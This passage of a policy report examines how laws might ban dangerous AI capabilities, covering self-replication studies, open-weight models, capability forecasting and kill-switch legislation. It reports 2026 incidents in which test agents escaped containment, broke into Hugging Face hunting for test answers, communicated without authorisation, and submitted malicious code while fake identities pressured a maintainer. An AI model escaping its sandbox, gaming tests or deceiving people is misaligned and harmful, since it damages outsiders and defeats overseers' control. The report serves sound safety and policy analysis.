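Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because Pan's study and RepliBench had conflicting results. Both studies were reasonable for their purposes, but Pan's tested a whole replication under easy conditions, RepliBench tested many separate skills, and neither showed a model replicating through a realistic series of obstacles. Uuk and colleagues ended their search for studies in August 2025, so their rating leaves out both 2026 experiments.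 They warn that assessments like theirs may systematically lag behind the models.

AI had crossed the Beijing line by June 2024 if giving a model a computer does not count as assistance. On a stricter reading, the model must find its own computers and keep them while people try to remove it, and nobody has shown that any model can do this.

Security experts tend to take the stricter view. One of them, Watkins, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently copy itself because of the resources required. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes,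 while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. The experts are probably right about the largest models, but their argument weakens as small models improve.

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 essay on red lines, complains that when a capability arrives, "we get an argument about definitions after deployment". The history of replication supports this quite well. The essay also claims that current systems are far over the line, but the support for this is weaker. It cites Anthropic's remark that Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of its automated tests of autonomy, which is not a result on replication.

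More testing may not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities responsibly. A fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing a model onto other people's computers. A regulator who used the strict reading would therefore probably not get the evidence until an accident happened. A regulator who used the lenient reading would have to ban models that people have been running at home since 2024, apparently without trouble. The best compromise is probably to write into the law a particular test that states how much help the model gets, and accept that the choice is a little arbitrary.

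### Models that nobody can recall

A late result still has some use with a closed model, because a government can order the company to switch the model off. But when Pan's team published its study, the 11 models it covered were already on an unknown number of computers around the world.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers cannot patch the weaknesses of such models, because they no longer host them, and that users can switch off any monitoring. A government could order websites to remove the files, which would make them harder to find but would not delete copies people already have. A ban on possession, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would immediately make everyone who has the files an offender. Prosecutors would surely ignore most of these people, and the few who wanted a self-copying model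 for bad reasons would keep it.

Open release also makes replication itself easier. Obtaining the weights is one of the four skills in RepliBench, and an open model's weights can be downloaded instead of stolen from a company that guards them, as a closed model's would have to be. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the public copy of the Qwen weights without being prompted to, instead of transferring its own copy.

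Nobody can enforce decisions about a model after its weights are published, so a test before publication has to be stricter than a test before a normal product launch. A company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards later if somebody invents better scaffolding, but the publisher of an open model has to allow in advance for the scaffolding and further training that other people will use.

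Publishers get some notice, because the Institute estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. When a closed model first replicates in a test, a government has roughly that long to decide what to do about open models of similar ability. This is little time for a legislature, but it might be enough for an agency that already had the power to act. The agency would also need authority abroad, because an American or European rule on publication would not bind Alibaba and Z.ai, the Chinese companies that made most of the open-weight models that succeeded in the 2026 experiments.

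### Component skills as early warnings

A better hope is that models will learn to do some part of replication well before the whole, since the whole requires every step to succeed. If copying takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time, it completes all four about 6% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes all four 81% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore produces a late, rapid rise in the full ability, and a ban that covers only the full ability will seem to have been broken suddenly.

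Air and colleagues' results for three generations of Claude, with refusals left out, look much like this.

| Model | Released | Broke into the machine | Moved the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Models learned to break into an easy target too early for that skill to be much use as a signal. A rule triggered by it would have stopped Opus 4, which almost never finished a copy. Moving the weights was a better signal because it became reliable in November 2025, one release before the whole process did. But that was only three months earlier, and training and testing a model takes 134 days in the hypothetical schedule described earlier in this report, so the successor would already have been in training when the warning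 came.

The other two families in the study show the same order. OpenAI's GPT-5 logged in to the target machine in 90% of runs but never produced a copy, and two releases later GPT-5.4 produced one in 33%. An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took control of the target in 36% of runs but never produced a copy, while its successor of the same size produced one in 13%. The pattern holds in all three families, though all the results come from one easy target. Because the researchers tested the older models in the same study as the newer ones, the warnings are visible only in hindsight.

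Warnings available at the time have a mixed record. RepliBench counts as a success because by summer 2025 it had shown models doing well at the early steps of replication and badly at the later ones, and within a year Air and colleagues had models completing the whole process against weak targets. Earlier component tests were falsely reassuring. OpenAI still reported poor results on the sub-tasks in December 2024 and February 2025, months after the release of open models that could copy themselves to a machine provided to them.

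A model's score on a general benchmark may be a cruder signal of its ability to replicate. Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, and none replicated unless it scored above 39 on LiveBench, which covers skills such as reasoning and coding. Success also rose with the score (correlation about 0.69). A developer can run such a benchmark on a checkpoint, long before anyone builds a replication test. But the cut-off comes from those 32 models, and nobody seems to have checked whether it predicts replication in others.

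Using such signals also requires a rule for responding to them, and the companies have loosened theirs. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for models that reached its autonomous replication threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in 2024 and removed autonomous replication from its list of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Over roughly the same period, the success rate in the Institute's tests rose from 5% to 60%.

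Anthropic's researchers have forecast one ability before it appeared. In October, they estimated from recent rates of improvement that a small open model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they called the estimate rough. A worm running on such a model would spread slowly, with infected devices doubling every few days, but there would be "no centralized point to shut off", as the company put it in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). It advised making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which these replicators are "here to stay". Developers could also wait to publish the weights of the next small model until somebody has tested whether it can replicate, which would delay the release by a few weeks.

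## Claude Mythos Preview and the July 2026 test incidents

Testing a model before publishing it helps only if the test comes early enough and does no damage itself. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved far better at hacking than its predecessors, and staff were using it before the company had finished measuring its hacking ability. In July, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, agents in a UK government test tried to slip malicious code into a real software project.

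### An ability that nobody trained for

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack before going home and had a working one by morning.

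Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues call the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say that the same improvements make the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic therefore could not easily have avoided the ability without making the model worse at programming.

The earlier model for comparison is Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

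| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 programs | 10 programs |

The Firefox result should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, explains that the test left out some of the browser's normal defences and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the testers removed those flaws.

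Someone following only the CyberGym score would have seen steady progress and missed the jump in tests that require a whole attack. Replication showed the same pattern, in which the full ability arrives suddenly once each step becomes reliable. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried in internal testing by the model's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to combine those blocks into a complete one.

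### What Anthropic expected, and when it knew

Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in earlier models, appears in later ones, and nobody predicted it from the earlier ones. Mythos Preview is a borderline case. Opus 4.6 had already succeeded twice at writing such attacks, in an experiment that cost about $4,000 in total, and Anthropic called even that "concerning" at the time. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and judged it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. A careful observer in February would therefore have expected AI to learn to write these attacks, probably soon, but would have had little basis for predicting that the next model would do it.

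Anthropic did have some general warning. According to the system card, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the public announcement.

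Carlini and colleagues describe their April findings as the work of the past month, which suggests that most of the hacking tests took place after internal use had begun. In March, Anthropic had published its view that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but it would have misled a regulator who used it as a guide to the state of the art, because Anthropic's staff already had the next model when it was published.

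The 24-hour review did not catch everything either. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally, and that early versions occasionally took reckless actions. Late in its evaluations, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

The company then decided not to sell the model and gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. Anthropic states that its scaling policy, the voluntary rules under which it tests for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model from sale. This is slightly alarming, because the most consequential safety decision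 about the model depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had been in force, it would presumably have covered Mythos Preview, because its list of precursors includes hacking. Anthropic would then have been in breach before it had a test that could detect the breach. The law would also have forbidden the partners' defensive work. By 7 April the red team had found thousands of serious flaws, and software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of what it had found. Deleting the model would have left the unpatched flaws in place for another developer's model to find.

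### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with a test of the same ability. Its staff were measuring how good several models were at hacking to decide what safeguards each would need on release. They used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI (2026) ran them without the filters that stop customers from using its products for risky hacking.

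Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading product at the time. The containment around the test failed, and the agents reached the internet and then the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had got it, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

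The dates show how long it took for the right people to find out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents from a training run get onto the internet without permission | One internal team sees some of it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Security staff, who do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
| 8 July | With repairs made, agents in the test get back onto the internet | Nobody responsible for the test |
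| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects it within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a warning | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a post by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that it was itself the source of the attack. OpenAI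 told the public on 21 July.

Sanders's office complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, roughly the gap between 8 and 19 July. A longer delay began in late May. Someone at OpenAI saw the behaviour almost as soon as it started, but the information did not reach the people who decided in July that it was safe to resume testing.

Those first weeks are also relevant to whether harm can begin before training ends. In May, the agents were in reinforcement learning, part of post-training, and gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them for that work. OpenAI later found that agents had communicated with each other without authorisation and probed the systems around them more often as one of the model's training runs went on.

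OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed it partly to missing safeguards and partly to its training of the models, which learned to cheat, rarely gave up on impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI was already monitoring the models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company locked away the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

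### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The institute ran its routine test from 25 to 28 July. Seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges in two simulated corporate networks, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts. The testers had switched off safeguards to see the most the models could do, as OpenAI's testers had. Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there.

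In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that fake online identities then pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed. The institute says in its paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, that to the best of its knowledge "no real-world harm resulted".

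The institute ended the tests once it detected the activity. Later the same day, it cut off all access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. It had published its account by 5 August. This was a much better response than OpenAI's, but it did not prevent agents from acting against real people and organisations for four days.

Anthropic reported four more cases, all in hacking tests by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. OpenAI had intended to test without a connection, but its agents found one. The institute had intended to allow a connection but failed to control it, and Anthropic's partner had one without knowing. A law that simply required developers to test in isolation would have best addressed the partner's cases, and perhaps the institute's,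 but OpenAI thought it was already testing in isolation.

### Making the test safe

A rule that applied at release would not have affected any of these cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI never planned to release its research model. Mythos 5 was already available to some customers, but the version in the UK test had its safeguards switched off, and no release review covers what testers later do with that version.

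Bans on a capability depend on tests of the most harmful things a model can do, which makes the tests themselves dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Testing that way would be much safer, but it would measure what the product does rather than the model's full capabilities. A developer could then pass the test with a model that would be illegal without that software and those instructions.

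Monitoring largely avoids this conflict, because a program that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agents less capable. OpenAI now requires it for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Reading everything a large test produces takes a lot of computing power, which is probably why OpenAI had not done it before. Monitoring also works only while the models' written reasoning matches their actual reasoning.

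A law that relies on testing could make these rules compulsory, and should also specify who may restart a test after an incident. OpenAI resumed testing on 8 July because it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. It might not have done so if it had needed approval from someone outside the team who was required to ask what the agents had been doing since May. Handing the tests to a government body would not be enough, since the UK institute is one of the most experienced testers in the world.

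Checking models more often during training also raises the risk of an escape. A 120-day training run with a test every ten days needs twelve tests. If each test had, for illustration, a 1% chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one would be about 11%. Regulators would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of learning about dangerous capabilities earlier. Some early tests could use milder tasks that need no internet connection and only modest computing power.

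### Did the tests work?

These events can also be read more favourably, because tests are meant to find problems before customers do, and these did. Anthropic learned that its model was a powerful hacking tool, kept it from the public and gave defenders a head start. OpenAI learned that its training was producing agents that would attack outsiders to get a higher score, and stopped to fix it. The UK institute found similar behaviour, with no known harm to anyone, and made its findings public.

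This seems mostly right for Mythos Preview. The main danger was that criminals would use the model, and testing before release comes early enough for that danger, as METR accepts. But the weights existed for at least six weeks before the announcement, and anyone who stole them would have had an attack tool that nobody else could match. The test also worked only because the company acted on a result that its own policy allowed it to ignore.

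The favourable reading is weaker for OpenAI. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, but OpenAI learned from a security alert that agents would break out of it and attack another company, after the victim had already caught them. That discovery doesn't make the test a success. The information was still valuable, and OpenAI would have learned much less if it had never tested the model.

The UK case falls in between, because no attack succeeded. That was partly luck, since the outcome depended on a volunteer maintainer who had not agreed to take part and had no reason to expect an AI with several identities.

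These incidents are not a reason to test less, because a developer that stopped testing would still have the dangerous model and would discover the danger through its customers or on its own network. But supporters of a ban cannot treat the test as a neutral measurement, like weighing plutonium.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind that incident. The printed text is dated 13 July, when the agents were still at work and OpenAI did not know about the incident, so the bill cannot have been written in response to it.

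The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order measures up to a full shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, whereas the Sanders bill would have the government supervise their destruction.

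Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the Act as giving the government power over models it deems too dangerous. The text is narrower, since the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Only the last requires harm, so the Act could let the government step in fairly early when a product on sale starts to misbehave.

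The Act could not have prevented any of the three cases. Its list does not include hacking ability, so Mythos Preview would not have triggered it. The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which describes both July incidents. A government lawyer might argue that OpenAI's agents left the test when they left the company's computers. Even then, the Act probably does not cover the research model, because it was never offered to outsiders. OpenAI was also already able to stop the test, and began doing so on the day of the alert. Before that, it did not know it needed to.

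Lieu also cites an export control order that the Commerce Department issued on 12 June. It took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after the government had concluded that their safeguards could not prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. Lieu calls this improvisation with "a blunt trade instrument", and has a point about the lack of intermediate options. But the government acted on a forecast of harm, and the bill's emergency power applies only after an incident. The bill would therefore not have authorised the intervention that Lieu wants to give a proper legal basis.

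Lieu was still pressing for the Act's passage on 6 August, his office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Like the Sanders bill, the Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The reporting duty would be the easiest part to make preventive. Congress could extend it to models that a company uses only internally, count a test as an incident once agents act outside it, and start the 15-day deadline when any employee notices the incident. OpenAI's report on the events of late May would then have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

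## Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller models

Tests and incident reports require an existing model. If a developer could forecast what a planned model will be able to do, it could decline to build a prohibited one, and a regulator could ask to see the forecast before training started. Developers already make such forecasts for commercial reasons. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so a company first trains a series of small models and extrapolates from them. This works very well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for the abilities that a law might ban.

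### Scaling laws

A model in pretraining predicts the next word of a text, and developers measure how badly it does with a number called the loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and its units are called nats. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that gave each a probability of about 37% would have a loss of 1. The test loss is the loss on text that the developers kept out of training.

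As developers use more computing power, the test loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The exponent b is a small negative number, so the loss falls as a power of C. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the training run, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Staff estimate a, b and c from small models, then put the planned model's C into the formula. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the part of the loss above c by about a fifth, and a thousandfold increase would halve it.

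A developer cannot tell from the loss which tasks a model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 100,000, and a larger model learns it, raising the probability it gives those words from 1% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by about 0.00005, which nobody would notice among the other improvements.

Researchers have tried to bridge this gap with a second law that predicts scores on particular tasks from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that a simple law of this kind fitted closely only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. This is a problem for regulators because companies change their training methods between generations, so a forecaster's small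 models may differ from the planned model in more than size.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. Staff fitted the formula above to models that had used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computing power. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, using no results from that run, and the forecast was very accurate.

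OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions and checks whether they work. GPT-4 passed 67% of the problems, against 48% for GPT-3.5. The company extrapolated the average of −log(pass rate) instead of the pass rate itself, and found that this average follows a falling power law as computing power grows. On such a curve, steady progress can look like a sudden leap in the pass rate. For example, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a −log of 4.6. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves that figure, the next three increases will raise the pass rate to 10%, 32% and 56%.

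OpenAI staff used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to sort the problems into six groups by difficulty and predict GPT-4's pass rate on each. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. The method uses the logarithm of each pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only if every small model solves each problem at least once, given enough attempts. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable for OpenAI's purposes, but an ability that a law bans will probably resemble them, in that small models never succeed at it. If models a thousand times smaller could already do it sometimes, the ban would face other problems.

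In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model reads about a bet and its outcome, then judges whether taking the bet was sensible given the odds. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse, probably because they had learned to judge a bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI published no forecast for the results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's score in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. It also published no forecast of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and outside testers had to examine a trained model to find out.

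### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that appear only in larger models and concluded that they could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller ones. In one of its examples, recounted in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), models seemed incapable of an arithmetic task until training reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which accuracy suddenly began to rise.

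In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that jumps typically appear when the scoring is all-or-nothing, for instance when an answer must match exactly. If researchers instead record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, progress looks smooth.

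Full replication arrives suddenly because the chances of success at each step multiply, and the same effect can produce a jump on any all-or-nothing test. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has the same chance of success at each.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Practically 0% |
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0% |
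| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step of a task can rise from 80% to 95% while its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%, so the improvement looks much larger when only the finished task is graded. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) reports that Okawa and colleagues demonstrated the same effect.

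A ban on autonomous replication applies to the whole task, and rightly so, because a program that completes nine steps out of ten has not copied itself. Marking the steps separately makes the graph smoother but doesn't change when the model first succeeds. A regulator could forecast the success rate for each step and multiply the rates, but this may make the ban less easy to enforce than it seems. Snell and colleagues similarly point out that in many settings relevant to policy, the measure people care about may be inherently all-or-nothing.

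Multiplying per-step success rates also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a law bans models that succeed at least 50% of the time on a ten-step task, which requires getting each step right 93.3% of the time. A forecast of 90% per step that is accurate to within five points is a good one, but it puts success on the whole task anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the forecaster still cannot say whether the model will be legal. On a hundred-step task, raising per-step success from 99% to 99.5% raises success on the whole task from 37% to 61%, which crosses the 50% line.

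Success rates on real tasks do not follow this simple multiplication. Models can go back and fix mistakes, so they succeed more often than the table shows, or they can fail at the same step every time and never succeed. In Palisade's replication tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was already good at the early steps but still usually failed at the last. A forecaster needs to know which step limits the model and when models will be able to do it.

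### Do the jumps go away with better measurement?

The early studies of emergent abilities compared only a handful of models, so a steep curve could look like a step. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined many more models on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and found smooth S-shaped curves. Its method could accurately predict scores on these tasks even from models that performed poorly.

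Other jumps in ability seem to be real. Snell and colleagues found jumps on two standard benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense, even when they scored the models by probability. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value. A forecaster who knew that value in advance could use the scaling law to work out how large the model would have to be, but the value is hard to find before any model has reached it.

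Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined open models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting weights. The models had to continue a short sequence by repeating an earlier pattern. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and those that did learned at very different points in training. All ten versions of each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In an individual model, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

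These models are very small, and larger ones learned more reliably, which suggests that chance matters mainly near the size at which an ability first appears. But a ban needs forecasts for models near that size. A company trains its largest model once, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how such models behave on average could give only a probability that the run would produce the ability.

The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than it seems. Progress averaged over many tasks and models is mostly smooth, but one model may still gain one ability quite suddenly. Companies plan their investments around the average, while a ban on a named ability depends on whether a particular model has it.

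### Predicting an ability that small models lack

Small models all score about zero on a hard task, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate to a larger model. Recent methods address this by making the task easier for the small models in a controlled way.

Snell and colleagues found that training models further on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller model size, and that more examples reduce that size further. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples and fitted the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. They then extrapolated the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the pretraining loss at which a model would show the ability without extra training.

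They tested this on open models, using checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would gain four abilities. Every prediction was within 0.1 nats of the correct loss. The method could predict abilities in models trained with 4.3 times as much computing power on the general knowledge test and 3.9 times on primary-school maths problems, but only 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common sense.

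In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of coding problems. They put the point 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and translated that into about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold difference in size, although the errors on the four tests were often much smaller. Nobody can check the LLaMA 2 forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

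A range of about four is also inconvenient for a company that gives each generation ten times the computing power of the last, because the previous model is too small to forecast from. The company would have to build an intermediate model with a quarter of the new model's computing power. That model would be expensive and might itself turn out to have the banned ability. Snell and colleagues say their results fall "far short" of the thousandfold range that OpenAI achieved with tasks its small models could already do.

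The best method so far has closed much of that gap for maths problems. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November, give small models hints instead of extra training. A hint might be the first 30% of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words blanked out. With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get longer. The Stanford team found that help substitutes for size at a roughly constant rate, so a single formula can cover both:

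accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

In this formula, C is the logarithm of computing power, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in C that has the same effect as one unit of help. For example, if it were 3, one unit of help would have the same effect as a thousandfold increase in computing power. To make a forecast, the researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the planned model's value.

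They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models that differ mainly in scale. Using models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they forecast how a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, with about 25 billion parameters, would do on primary-school maths problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, within 3 points of the forecast. An ordinary scaling law forecast a score 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when the researchers added models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP.

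Across several model families and three maths and knowledge tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, an ordinary scaling law fitted to two small Qwen models predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a maths competition, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints, from the same two small models, was off by 3 points.

This is a big improvement, but a regulator could not simply adopt it. The forecast within 3 points relied on a stronger model to steer the small models' answers word by word. A company building the world's strongest model may not have one, and forecasts were poor when the researchers substituted models from the same family. Simpler hints work without a stronger model, but forecasts using only one kind were far off when the target had more than ten times the computing power, so the researchers had to average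 two kinds whose errors ran in opposite directions.

Luck also affects these forecasts. The average error on the Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points when each model size had only one random starting point, and 3.3 points when each had several.

The Stanford team also has not tried the method on safety tests or on long tasks that a model carries out with tools. They expect it to extend to such tasks, for instance by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. They estimate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so seeing a single success from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million on average. Hints would greatly reduce this cost by making success common enough to measure in fewer attempts.

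Other recent work has mostly made forecasts more accurate where a trend already exists. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a power law to predict the logarithm of a benchmark score directly from computing power, much as OpenAI did, without first predicting the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make forecasts and reports an average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The network's input includes the model's accuracy earlier in training, so a company could use it in this form only after starting the run.

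A ban makes forecasting easier in one way, because the law specifies which ability to forecast. Anthropic did not set out to build a model that was good at hacking, and may never have thought to forecast how many working Firefox attacks Mythos Preview could write. A company under a ban on self-replication would know to forecast that ability. But the two main methods are extra training and hints, so the company would have to teach small models to copy themselves or write a worked solution for self-copying. A government would want to make sure that neither the models nor the solution leaked.

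### Forecasting rare behaviour in a finished model

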